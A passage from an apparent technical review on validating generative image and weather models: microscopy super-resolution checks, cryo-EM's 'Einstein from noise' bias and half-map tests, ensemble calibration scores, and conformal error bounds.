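Judges designed for photographs also might not work well on scans. The people who rated the photographs could rely on everyday knowledge of walls and faces, and the questions in VHA cover things like objects, text and texture. A false vessel a few pixels wide might not change any of the answers.

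## How can microscope images be checked below the instrument's resolution?

Microscopists, unlike radiologists, can often choose what they image. They can image a structure whose dimensions they already know, move a specimen to a higher-resolution instrument, or record the same field of view thousands of times.

They need such checks because light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a glowing molecule appears as a blurred spot. By the usual rule, the Rayleigh criterion, two molecules are distinguishable if they are at least

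$$r = 0.61\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

apart. Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For yellow light of 580 nm and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, the distance is 253 nm. Most proteins are only a few nanometres across.

### Recording detail and inferring it

Optical super-resolution gets past this limit by making additional measurements. STED microscopes use a second laser to suppress the glow around the edge of the illuminated spot, so light comes only from its centre. Structured illumination (SIM) projects stripes onto the specimen and combines several exposures. Localization microscopy makes the molecules blink, so only a few are lit in any frame. Software can then find the centre of each spot much more precisely than the spot's width. If the spot has a standard deviation $s$ and the camera collects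 $N$ photons, the error is at best about $s/\sqrt N$, which is about 4 nm for $s = 84$ nm and 400 photons. Combining thousands of frames gives a map of the molecules.

Computational super-resolution starts from an ordinary blurred image and infers the detail with a prior. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* points out that structured illumination and localization microscopy have always relied on computed reconstructions too. The difference is that their recordings contain evidence about the detail. These methods need extra recording, which biologists would like to avoid because it takes time and its intense light can damage living cells.

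### Specimens with a known structure

Researchers can test either kind of method by imaging something whose structure is known. They can make a ruler by folding DNA into a rigid shape, called DNA origami, and attaching dye molecules to it at chosen distances. Cells also contain a natural standard, the nuclear pore. One of its proteins, Nup96, forms a ring about 107 nm across with eight corners, roughly 42 nm apart. If an image shows the eight corners at the right distances, the whole process, from dye to software, can resolve 42 nm in that specimen.

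A familiar shape is a weak test of a generative model, because a network trained on many pores could draw eight corners on any blurred spot of the right size. In real images, some corners are missing because some labels fail to attach. If each corner is visible with a probability of 90%, only 43% of pores show all eight. A network that always draws complete rings would then be wrong about more than half of the pores, even though its pores would look better than the real ones. Incomplete pores, and rulers with lengths the network has not seen, are therefore better tests.

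Even a real success with rulers may not carry over to tissue, because a ruler has a few dyes against a dark background, while the molecules in a cell can be crowded and partly out of focus.

### Comparing the output with a finer instrument

Microscope images can be checked against images of the same specimen from a finer instrument. *DeBCR* (2026) did this for actin, a protein whose filaments give cells their shape. It compared several networks that sharpened confocal microscope images, using STED images of the same cells as the reference. Most networks gave visually similar results, but the two generative models, a diffusion model and a network called TAGAN, produced patterns that do not appear in the STED images. However, the paper scored the comparison with PSNR and root-mean-square error, neither of which measures the number of false filaments.

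Microscopy enhancement networks are usually evaluated by how similar their output is to a reference image. *Recent Advancements in Microscopy Image Enhancement using Deep Learning* (Dutta, Barauh and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 networks and reports PSNR or SSIM, two general measures of this similarity, for 18 of them. It gives no score for invented structure for any of the 22.

The second instrument also has limits. *Fluorescence radial fluctuation enables two-photon super-resolution microscopy* uses SIM images as ground truth and notes that such a reference is usually hard to get for biological specimens. SIM typically only doubles the resolution of a conventional light microscope, so it can confirm structures of around 100 nm but not 30 nm.

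*'In silico labelling'* describes a plan to generate finer images in stages. One generative model would turn an image of unlabelled cells into a fluorescence image, and another would sharpen fluorescence images towards single molecules, with localization microscopy as an intermediate step. Evaluators could test each stage against its own finer instrument, but a good result for the second stage would not rule out errors passed on from the first. For example, if the first model produces a cluster of molecules that isn't in the cells, the second may resolve that false cluster into dots.

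### Repeat images and error maps

Without a finer instrument, microscopists can compare two images of the same field by Fourier ring correlation, often after dividing the frames of one recording into two sets. *C9ORF72-derived poly-GA DPRs undergo endocytic uptake in iAstrocytes*, a study of protein fibrils in cells, applied this method block by block and found an average resolution of about 50–60 nm. As with the medical networks, any error that both images share counts as signal.

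Culley, Albrecht and colleagues introduced a different check, SQUIRREL, in *Quantitative mapping and minimization of super-resolution optical imaging artifacts* (2018). It compares a super-resolved image with an ordinary, diffraction-limited image of the same region. It blurs the super-resolved image, adjusts the blur until the two images match as closely as possible, and maps the remaining differences. It also reports two overall scores, which *Obtaining super-resolved images at the mesoscale through super-resolution radial fluctuations* defines as the correlation between the images (RSP) and their root-mean-square difference (RSE).

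In an image of microtubules, the thin tubes that run through a cell, Culley and colleagues found large errors where tubes crossed or overlapped. Too many molecules glow close together there for localization software to separate them. SQUIRREL's comparison with the ordinary image is useful evidence here because that image was recorded separately and the software did not use it. But a network that sharpens a single ordinary image takes that image as its input. SQUIRREL then checks only whether the output is consistent with the input, and a network can learn to pass that check even if its fine detail is wrong.

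Errors much smaller than the blur barely show up in either case. For example, two equally bright molecules 35 nm apart look almost the same as one molecule of twice the brightness. With a blur of 253 nm by the Rayleigh criterion, the pair's spot is about 2% wider along one axis and its peak is about 2% lower. The two spots have a correlation of 0.9999. An error map would show this difference only if the noise were very low and the blur were known almost exactly, but SQUIRREL estimates the blur from the images themselves.

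Marsh, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-diffraction error mapping for localisation microscopy images*, map errors below the diffraction limit by comparing images with a sharper reference. They produce this reference with their method, HAWK, which separates overlapping molecules by when they blink and so reduces bias in crowded regions. But HAWK needs a series of frames with changing brightness, so it cannot check a single snapshot of a moving cell.

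Another approach trains a network to find the errors. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2025) uses one network to make an image of unstained tissue look chemically stained and another to remove the virtual stain. A detector called AQuA-Net examines the images from repeated round trips and classifies the stain as acceptable or not, without a real stained image for comparison. It was trained on kidney and lung images that included many kinds of deliberately introduced errors, and it worked on tissue from new patients. But the reverse network is learned, not a physical model, so a false nucleus could reappear after the round trip if that network turns it into a plausible unstained nucleus.

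### A network that separates molecules 35 nm apart

In *Calibration-free single-frame super-resolution fluorescence microscopy*, Dostálová, Vašinka and colleagues (2025) present a network that reportedly resolves pairs of molecules like the one in the example above. The network sharpens a single camera frame, taken in 150 ms, without any information about the microscope. They trained it only on simulated images with many different blurs and noise levels.

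The figure of 35 nm comes from a simulation. The researchers placed two equally bright molecules at the same point, moved them apart in small steps and ran the network on each image. They counted the pair as resolved when the brightness between the two peaks dropped by at least 26.3%. With little noise, the network resolved the pair at a separation of 0.138 times the Rayleigh distance, or 35 nm for their microscope.

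The network must infer the blur from the image. In training, some simulated blurs were stretched along a random axis, and a single molecule with a slightly stretched blur looks almost the same as a close pair. A direct control would be to show the network many such single molecules and count how often it draws two. Dostálová and colleagues instead tested distorted blurs on a star-shaped pattern of molecules and measured the average error.

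The researchers also tested real images of terrylene, a dye whose molecules permanently stop glowing over time. The network received only the first and most crowded frame. To make the reference, the researchers started with the last frame, where the few remaining molecules were easy to locate. They then worked back to the first frame, subtracting each frame from the one before it to locate the additional molecules. This is a clever use of repeat images because the later frames contain information that the network never received.

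On all three test images, the network's output was closer to this reference than the outputs of three established methods. Its mean absolute error was 33–35% lower than the next best method's on two images but only 5% lower on the third. Of these methods, Richardson–Lucy deconvolution, which has no learned prior, filled noisy areas with roughly evenly spaced false molecules. ThunderSTORM tended to merge overlapping molecules into one, and the neural network DECODE left some out.

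These scores don't test the 35 nm figure, though. The researchers smoothed both the output and the reference before comparing them, using a filter with a standard deviation of two fine pixels, or about 29 nm. This filter merges two equal spots into a single peak if they are less than two standard deviations, or about 58 nm, apart. Two molecules 35 nm apart would therefore appear as one peak in both smoothed images, and an output showing a single molecule midway between them would score almost as well.

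Success with scattered molecules is also weak evidence about dense structures. Each training image contained at most 25 randomly placed molecules, or about 3 per square micrometre on this microscope. If all the Nup96 labels on one nuclear pore glowed at once, up to 32 molecules would share a single blurred spot. The input would then determine far less about each molecule, and the network would have to rely on a prior learned from randomly placed molecules.

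Dostálová and colleagues applied the network to densely packed chromatin (DNA with its proteins) in mouse tissue. It found many more molecules than the other methods did in the noisy centre of the image. They consider its image the most consistent of the three, but they had no reference for this sample, so the extra molecules could be real or artefacts. The sample also came from a recording with many frames, so it doesn't clearly test what one frame can support.

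### Einstein from noise

The best-known case of a method producing convincing detail from noise comes from electron cryo-microscopy (cryo-EM). Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with so few electrons that each image is mostly noise. They then align the images with a reference, average them and use the result as the next reference. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in one set of images, the signal at a resolution of 10 ångströms (1 nm) was about 40 times weaker than the background.

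Aligning images to an expected structure before averaging them can produce that structure from pure noise. Suppose each image consists of two pixels whose values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scientist believes that the images show a cell whose left pixel is brighter, but that some images are reversed, so she flips every image in which the right pixel is brighter and then averages them all. The left pixel is now always the larger of two random numbers, so it averages +0.56 and the right pixel averages −0.56, which matches the cell she expected.

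With more pixels, the same procedure can produce a face. If $x$ is a photograph of Einstein and $n_i$ an image of pure noise, the scientist looks for the shift $\hat R_i$ at which the photograph best matches the noise, then undoes the shift and averages all $M$ images:

$$\hat R_i = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\langle n_i, T_\ell x\rangle, \qquad \hat x = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} T_{-\hat R_i}\,n_i.$$

Here $T_\ell$ shifts an image by $\ell$, and the angle brackets measure how well two images match. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reproduces a figure in which an image of Einstein emerges from 1,000 images of white noise.

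Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, explain this by proving that as the number of images $M$ grows, the phases of the average converge to those of the photograph, with squared error falling in proportion to $1/M$. The face is recognizable even if the strengths of the waves don't match, because the phases determine where the edges lie. More data makes the false result clearer. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, prove a similar result for rotated objects and show that the bias persists when the data contain a weak signal.

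The bias can enter even before the alignment. Software often finds the proteins in a large image by searching for patches that resemble a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) analyses this search when the image contains no proteins. The search then selects the patches of noise that happen to look most like the template, so their average also resembles the template.

In 2013, *PNAS* published a structure of an HIV surface protein with a claimed resolution of about 6 Å. Critics questioned whether the images contained the protein at all. One of them was Richard Henderson, who used the Einstein example as a warning. The original team defended its work in *Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013). Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that new structures of the protein that appeared that autumn conflicted with the disputed one, and that some scientists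 called for a retraction.

The team later released its HIV images, and *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) compared them with noise by aligning both to the published structure. Noise gave essentially the same correlation curve as the HIV images, and both curves were consistent with a resolution of 6 Å. Heymann then aligned the HIV images using only detail coarser than 20 Å. Any finer structure in the images should still have appeared in their average, but the resolution reached only 18 Å. For two undisputed structures, a blood protein from a snail-like animal and the shell of a virus, the real images did much better than noise. Heymann concluded that the HIV images were indistinguishable from noise.

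### Independent halves and substituted noise

One remedy is to divide the images into two halves at the start and process them separately, each with its own reference. Researchers compare the two structures by Fourier shell correlation (FSC) only at the end of each round or of the whole analysis. Any noise mistaken for structure in one half is then unlikely to match the noise in the other. If the halves share a reference throughout, the same false detail can appear in both structures, just as two sets of flipped noise both end up with the brighter pixel on the left.

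With independent errors, agreement between the halves also gives an estimate of accuracy. The correlation between the combined structure and the unknown truth is

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{FSC}}{1+\text{FSC}}}.$$

Cryo-EM researchers often report the resolution at which the FSC falls to 0.143, because $C$ is then 0.5.

Chen and colleagues developed a second remedy that works even if the halves are not independent. They copy the images and replace everything finer than a chosen scale with noise that has the same power spectrum. Scrambling the phases is enough to do this. They then process the copy exactly like the original. Any correlation between the copy's two halves at those finer scales is false, since the copy contains no fine structure.

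Let $S$ be the power of the real structure at some scale, $O$ that of noise that the processing has built into both halves, and $R$ that of the remaining random noise. The original images give $\text{FSC}_t$ and the altered ones $\text{FSC}_n$:

$$\text{FSC}_t = \frac{S+O}{S+O+R}, \qquad \text{FSC}_n = \frac{O}{O+R}.$$

The correlation due to real structure follows from the two:

$$\text{FSC}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{FSC}_t-\text{FSC}_n}{1-\text{FSC}_n} = \frac{S}{S+O+R}.$$

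For example, with $S=2$, $O=1$ and $R=2$, the original halves have a correlation of 0.6 and the altered ones 0.33. The corrected value is 0.4.

A test of this method used 43,758 images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase. When both halves shared a reference, the resolution seemed to be 6.3 Å, but the correction changed it to 7.0 Å. About half of the correlation at 7 Å came from noise. Fully independent halves showed no false correlation, and another program reached 6.4 Å.

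The test's result depends on where the substitution starts. If it removes detail that the alignment needs, the altered images align badly and build up less false structure, which makes the original look better than it is. The test also cannot detect bias from the initial reference, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One reason they mention for many laboratories not having adopted independent halves, a method known for at least 12 years, is that overfitting made results look more impressive.

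### Could generative models be tested the same way?

The photograph in the Einstein experiment plays the same role as the prior in a generative model. Splitting the data works in cryo-EM because each half can start from a very blurred reference, so fine detail that appears in both halves has to come from the images. A generative model has no equally blank starting point, because it gets much of its fine detail from its training data.

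Developers could train two networks on separate sets of specimens and give each one a separate exposure of the same field. Comparing their outputs would reveal details that depend on chance differences in training. Dostálová and colleagues found that even copies of DECODE trained with identical data and settings performed differently. But both networks would learn the same typical structures, so they could produce the same false details, and the formula for $C$ would then overstate their accuracy.

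Noise substitution carries over better, though it measures something different here. One could scramble the finest detail recorded in two exposures, run the network on both and measure how well the outputs still agree at that scale. Any remaining agreement cannot come from the scrambled detail. In cryo-EM such agreement is overfitting, but a network may have correctly inferred fine structure from coarse structure, as when the outline of a ring indicates a nuclear pore. Subtracting the agreement would then discard correct inferences along with invented detail. The test measures how much the output depends on the prior, and checking whether the prior was right still requires a specimen of known structure.

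An even simpler test is to give the network a frame that contains only camera noise, so that any molecule in its output is false. This test would be interesting to run on the network of Dostálová and colleagues, because its output always has the same total brightness and every training image contained at least one molecule. It cannot return a black image, so its best possible output would spread the brightness evenly.

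When a network cleans up cryo-EM images, researchers can also test whether invented detail survives averaging. *Enhancing the signal-to-noise ratio and generating contrast for cryo-EM images* distinguishes errors that differ from image to image, which average out if the orientations are correct, from errors that the images share, which create false structure. To look for shared errors, the researchers reconstructed a protein complex from cleaned images, having already obtained a 3.3 Å structure from more than 300,000 original ones. A single image of a living cell can't be averaged this way, so both kinds of error remain.

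## Can an ensemble's uncertainty be trusted at scales nobody observes?

A network that returns a single microscope image doesn't show which molecules are doubtful. Generative weather models usually return an ensemble, and users read its spread as a measure of uncertainty. If eight of ten members put the stronger wind on the left slope, the stated probability is 80%. This figure is calibrated if the stronger wind is on the left in about 80% of all cases with that stated probability.

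Evaluators cannot tell from a single case whether an ensemble is calibrated, because each input has only one outcome. They therefore compare the ensemble's members with the outcomes across many cases.

### Where the truth falls among the members

The simplest comparison is a rank histogram. For each case, one counts how many of the $M$ members $x^{(m)}$ lie below the observed value $y$:

$$r = 1 + \#\{m : x^{(m)} < y\}.$$

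If the truth and the members come from the same distribution, all $M+1$ ranks are equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks over many cases is flat. With nine members, each rank should occur in 10% of cases. If the members vary only half as much as they should, and all values are normally distributed, the truth lies above all nine members in 24% of cases and below all nine in another 24%, so the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread produces a dome, and a consistent bias produces a slope.

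The spread-skill ratio compares the typical spread of the members with the typical error of their average:

$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\overline{s^2}}}{\text{RMSE}}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the members in one case, the bar denotes an average over cases, and RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble average. A ratio below 1 indicates too little spread. The first factor corrects for small ensembles. In the two-pixel cell, the members' variance at each pixel is 1, but the average of ten members has an expected squared error of 1.1. Without the correction, the ratio would be 0.95 for a perfect ensemble of ten and 0.82 for a perfect ensemble of two.

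The ratio of spread to error can be correct on average even when the spread is wrong every day. For example, if the spread should be 1 m/s on half of the days and 3 m/s on the others, an ensemble with a constant spread of 2.24 m/s has a ratio of 1. Average spread can also be misleading for rain. Miralles (2026), in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, tested a model that produces weather maps of the Nordic region on a 2.5 km grid. Its rain ensembles had too much spread overall, yet their 90% intervals contained only about 85% of the verifying values. A few members with extreme rain could explain this, because they increase the variance without widening the intervals on most days.

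### Why an ensemble can pass without using the input

A calibrated ensemble may still be useless. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that ignores its input and draws members from the long-run climate. Suppose a site's temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C over the years, and a good forecast ensemble reduces the uncertainty to 2 °C. Both ensembles have flat rank histograms and a spread-skill ratio of 1, but the forecast is sharper (its members vary less).

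The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes both properties into account. For an ensemble, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|x^{(m)}-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,l}|x^{(m)}-x^{(l)}|.$$

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second lowers the score when the members differ more from each other. On average, the score is lowest for an ensemble that samples the true distribution given the input. In the temperature example, with normal distributions and many members, the expected CRPS is 2.8 °C for the climate ensemble and 1.1 °C for the forecast.

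The CRPS also needs a correction for small ensembles. For two members in the left pixel of the two-pixel cell, there are three possibilities:

- Both are right (probability 1/4), and the score is 0.
- Both are wrong (probability 1/4), and the score is 2.
- They differ (probability 1/2), and the score is 0.5.

The expected score is 0.75, although an unlimited number of members from the same model would score 0.5. The fair CRPS replaces $M^2$ in the formula with $M(M-1)$. The score of two differing members then falls to 0, and the expected score is 0.5 for any ensemble size. But *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) points out that if all members but one match the observation, the last can take any value without affecting the fair score. Lang and colleagues therefore train with a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary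 CRPS.

A model can also ignore the input at fine scales only. Suppose the stronger wind is always on the windward slope, and the two wind directions are equally common. A model that ignores the wind direction and picks each slope with 50% probability is calibrated, because each slope has the stronger wind half the time. Its expected CRPS is 0.5, while a model that uses the wind direction could reach 0. A flat histogram therefore doesn't show whether the input leaves the fine detail undetermined or the model failed to infer it.

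### Right at every point, wrong as a map

The rank histogram and the CRPS normally evaluate one location at a time. Suppose a model draws each pixel of the two-pixel cell independently, as $m+1$ or $m-1$ with equal probability. Each pixel is perfectly calibrated, but in half of the members both pixels have the same value, which never happens in reality.

The energy score detects this by treating the whole map as one object. It has the same form as the CRPS, but replaces the absolute differences with distances between maps:

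$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\|x^{(m)}-y\| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{m,l}\|x^{(m)}-x^{(l)}\|.$$

The variogram score compares how much pairs of places differ. With weights $w_{ij}$ and an exponent $p$, it is

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m |x_i^{(m)}-x_j^{(m)}|^p\Big)^2.$$

For the two-pixel cell with many members, $p=1$ and a single pair of weight 1, the expected scores are as follows.

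| Ensemble | CRPS per pixel | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, equally often | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Each pixel drawn separately | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Stronger wind always on the left | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 |

The CRPS does not detect the faulty pairs that result from drawing each pixel separately. The variogram score does, but it uses only the size of the difference between the two pixels, so it cannot detect a model that always favours the left slope or an error of 5 m/s shared by both pixels.

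Schillinger and colleagues measured the effect on realistic maps. Their model, EnScale, turns daily output from global climate models, with cells about 250 km wide, into maps of Central Europe with 128 by 128 cells. It is trained to imitate eight combinations of a global and a regional climate model by minimising the energy score. They compared it with EasyUQ, a statistical method that turns a single prediction into a distribution separately at each place. They also ran CorrDiff, the diffusion model mentioned earlier, with new random noise for each day. The table gives the CRPS for simulated days from 2030 to 2039, which they had left out of training. "Patch maximum" is the highest value in each patch of 10 by 10 cells.

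| Method | Rain, each cell | Rain, patch maximum | Temperature, each cell | Temperature, patch maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyUQ | 1.94 | 11.37 | 1.22 | 2.25 |
| EnScale | 1.90 | 4.88 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| CorrDiff | 1.82 | 4.55 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

Cell by cell, EasyUQ almost matches EnScale, but its error for the heaviest rain in a patch is more than twice EnScale's because it draws each cell separately. If a storm has a 10% chance of soaking an entire patch of 100 cells and otherwise misses it, about 10% of ensemble members should have heavy rain there. Separate draws with a 10% chance in each cell would put heavy rain somewhere in the patch in practically every member, so a flood forecaster using them would greatly overestimate the risk.

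Optimising the energy score did not make EnScale's maps fully calibrated. Rank histograms of the highest value on each map showed that its maxima were too low for rain and too high for temperature, wind and solar radiation. Schillinger and colleagues point out that the ideal ensemble has the best energy score, but among imperfect ensembles, a slightly sharper one can score better than a better calibrated one.

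### What a model learns from its score

The energy score also becomes less sensitive when a map has many pixels. If fine detail accounts for 1% of the squared distance between two maps, removing it shortens the distance by only 0.5%. When a network is trained on this score, getting the detail right therefore improves the score very little.

Lang and colleagues tested how much the choice of training score matters for AIFS-CRPS, a global forecasting model with a resolution of about 1 degree. They first compared versions trained on the CRPS, the energy score of the whole globe and an energy score of small neighbourhoods. Outside the tropics, the three versions had practically the same forecast skill. In the tropics, the version trained on the neighbourhood score did best and the one trained on the global energy score did worst.

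The spectra differed much more. In a second experiment, they trained twelve smaller versions and compared how much variation their forecasts contained at each scale. The ordinary CRPS and the global energy score left small-scale variation poorly constrained, while scale-aware scores made it more realistic. One kind of scale-aware score smooths the forecasts and the reference with filters about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km wide, takes the differences between successive versions, and scores each range of scales separately. In the two-pixel cell, this would mean scoring the pixels' average and their difference separately, so that large variation in the average cannot hide the difference.

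Another kind of scale-aware training scores the waves that make up a map. Adding such a score helped less than the filters did, but giving extra weight to the small scales made the results very similar. Lang and colleagues conclude that the weights can matter as much as the mathematical form of the score, though they caution that larger models or longer training might reduce the differences. Scale-aware training also requires fine-scale data, because a model can't learn about single ridges from a reference with cells about 100 km wide, however the scales are weighted.

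In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect over time, with real observations. Their network makes hourly forecasts for 122 stations in the French Alps. They trained one version on the CRPS of each hour and another on the energy score of whole 42-hour series. The two versions had the same CRPS for temperature (0.76) and rain (0.10). But in an example for Zermatt, the members of the CRPS version were smooth, ordered curves that looked more like percentiles of the forecast than possible sequences of rain. The energy-score version varied more realistically, though still too little from hour to hour, especially for wind and rain.

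### Good calibration with unrealistic rain

*An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues, 2026) compares seven generative models and a regression network over New Zealand. The models turn daily weather fields with cells about 130 km wide into rain on a 12 km grid. The researchers trained them on 137 years of a regional climate simulation driven by one global model and tested them on simulations driven by four others. The inputs were coarsened versions of the regional simulations, so this was a perfect-model test.

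Two of the models were GANs, in which one network generates maps and another learns to tell them from real ones. Two used diffusion and three used flow matching. To test calibration, the researchers drew ten ensemble members for each day of 2097, a year left out of training, and made one rank histogram per model from all grid points and days. For four of the models, the table lists, in order, the standard deviation of the histogram (0 means flat), the distance between the rain's spectrum and the reference in 2070–2099, and the bias in the projected change of the heaviest daily rain of the year.

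| Model | Unevenness of histogram | Spectral error (dB) | Bias in change of extremes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResGAN-v1, a GAN | 0.133 | 0.73 | 0.0 |
| ResGAN-v2, a GAN | 0.038 | 1.90 | −6.9 |
| RCMFlow, flow matching | at most 0.016 | 4.16 | −6.8 |
| RCM-tFlow, flow matching | at most 0.016 | 0.62 | −1.7 |

RCMFlow had a nearly flat rank histogram, but its maps contained too much fine detail and its spectral error was the largest of the generative models. It also produced far too many days with more than 100 mm of rain. Such days are rare, so they have little effect on a histogram of all days. Rank also does not depend on the size of an error, so a member that exceeds the truth by 1 mm affects the histogram in the same way as one that exceeds it by 200 mm.

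ResGAN-v1, by contrast, produced members so similar that it was almost a regression model, yet it reproduced the change in extreme rain without bias on average. Only RCM-tFlow came close, and Rampal and colleagues acknowledge that both may have succeeded partly by luck. ResGAN-v1 would be a bad choice for a forecaster who needs tomorrow's probabilities, but a planner might reasonably prefer it to RCMFlow.

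Calibration also depends on how the members are drawn from a trained network, so a calibration result applies to a network together with its sampling settings. In one of the flow-matching models, a simple method of following the path from noise to map needed more than 100 steps to reach a spread-skill ratio near 1, while a method that also uses the direction from the previous step needed 25. Schillinger and colleagues changed CorrDiff's calibration without retraining it by drawing new noise for each day of a member. The original software uses the same noise for every day, and the change improved the energy score for temperature from 212 to 159.

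### Errors that cancel

A histogram that combines many places can be flat even if it would be flat at none of them. Take an ensemble of three members, so that the truth has four possible ranks. Suppose the forecasts are too low in valleys and too high on ridges:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valleys | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Ridges | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Combined | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

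Schillinger and colleagues keep errors in different places from cancelling by making a histogram for each location, measuring how far each one is from flat, and averaging those distances.

But each of these histograms combines all days. An ensemble may have too little spread in storms, which gives a U shape, and too much on calm days, which gives a dome. The two shapes can combine into a flat histogram at every location. To find such errors, evaluators have to separate the days by weather type, preferably using the forecast rather than the measurement, as with Vernier's strong winds.

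Dividing the cases into groups leaves less data in each. With nine members and 100 independent cases, each rank should occur ten times, but chance makes that number vary by about three. A group of 100 storms is therefore too small to reveal a modest error in the spread. A million pixels from those storms provide less information than a million independent cases would, because neighbouring pixels share the same weather.

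### Every test needs an observation

Rank histograms and CRPS both require observed values. If no observed wind maps exist at 100 m resolution, evaluators can average the ensemble members over 3 km cells and check those averages, or they can check single pixels at weather stations, as Shah and colleagues did when scoring Vernier's ensembles. Neither approach tests the calibration of whole 100 m maps.

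Testing only the averages can miss any error in the detail. Suppose a model's ensemble is perfectly calibrated for the cell average $m$. The two values within the cell could differ from $m$ by $(+1,-1)$ in every member, by $(+1,-1)$ or $(-1,+1)$ at random, or by $(+5,-5)$ or $(-5,+5)$ at random. The averages are the same in all three cases, so every calibration test of the averages gives the same result.

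A station in the left pixel would expose the model that adds 5, but checking whether the two pixels vary together correctly requires at least two stations in the same cell. The variogram score in *STIPP* works this way, comparing groups of neighbouring stations.

Developers can also check calibration at 12, 6 and 3 km and assume that it holds at finer scales. This extrapolation has the same weakness as Wald's protocol, because a model that is well calibrated for weather fronts can still be miscalibrated for features as small as hedges.

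An ensemble's spread looks the same whether or not it has been checked against observations. Miralles ran the Nordic model over France without retraining its networks. It produced 20 members with 81 weather variables at more than a million grid points, but no archive of matching fine-scale fields existed to compare them with, so their skill is unknown. The low-field MRI scans did have a reference, and there the spread between outputs mostly marked regions that are hard to reconstruct in any brain.

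An ensemble can pass a test against a simulation and still leave out part of the uncertainty. The New Zealand and EnScale ensembles are meant to cover what a regional climate model might have simulated. If that model makes every storm too weak, an ensemble perfectly calibrated to it will too, and its spread will not account for the error.

### Error bounds from a calibration sample

Conformal prediction estimates how large a model's errors usually are without relying on the model's own probabilities. It uses a calibration sample, a set of cases with known truth that were not used in training. Suppose there are 99 such cases and one new case. Before anyone looks at the errors, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors, which serves as the bound.

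The argument works for any model, however bad, and any distribution of errors, though a bad model gets a wide bound. But it assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases. If the calibration cases are summer days and the new one is a winter storm, 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. If a tenth of all days are stormy, a bound that fails on every stormy day can still be correct on 90% of days.

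Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use the idea to mark the parts of an image that a user can trust. They run a generative model several times on the same input and calculate how much the outputs vary at each pixel. The trusted region consists of the pixels whose variation is below a threshold $t$. They choose the largest $t$ for which the $n$ calibration images satisfy

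$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p\,\in\,\text{trusted}} D_p(Y_i,\hat Y_i) + \frac{3}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $D_p$ measures how much the true image $Y_i$ and the output $\hat Y_i$ differ around pixel $p$, on a scale from 0 to 3. The last term assumes the worst possible error for the new image. The method guarantees that the largest error in the trusted region of a new image is at most $\alpha$ on average. In a test on photographs, the measured error stayed just below the chosen $\alpha$.

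The guarantee can hold even when the trusted region is almost empty, so its usefulness depends on how much of the image that region covers. Adame and colleagues get larger regions by blurring both images before comparing them, in one example with a filter 64 pixels wide. Blurring makes the comparison less sensitive to small misplacements, but it also removes most of the detail that super-resolution adds, so a false wire a few pixels wide could lie in the trusted region without breaking the guarantee. They also suggest letting people mark the differences between calibration images and the model's outputs. This would cover visible false details, but in their example it left a large part of the image untrusted.

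Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, limit how many bad pixels go unmarked in images from inside the body. They count a pixel as bad if its true error is worse than a set level, such as 22 decibels, or roughly 8% of the full brightness range. A small network predicts the error at each pixel, and the software masks the pixels whose predicted error exceeds a threshold. The researchers use calibration videos to set this threshold so that the mask misses no more than a chosen share of the bad pixels. The table gives averages over 100 random divisions of the videos.

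| Images | Bad pixels missed (target 10%) | Image masked | Bad pixels missed (target 5%) | Image masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery, enlarged 2 times | 10.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Robotic surgery, enlarged 4 times | 9.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Digestive tract, enlarged 4 times | 10.2% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

These masks are small enough to use during an operation. At the same error limit, the method of Adame and colleagues masked almost the whole image, because a single bad pixel in the trusted region counts as a failure. The smaller masks give a weaker guarantee, since the 5% of bad pixels they miss could all belong to one false blood vessel or to one patient.

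There are also fewer independent cases than the number of pixels suggests. The formula for the threshold corrects for the number of pixels, but pixels from one video resemble each other, and only about ten surgery videos were available for each calibration. This may be why the mask sometimes missed slightly more than the target. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu list exchangeability and the reliance on averages as open problems.

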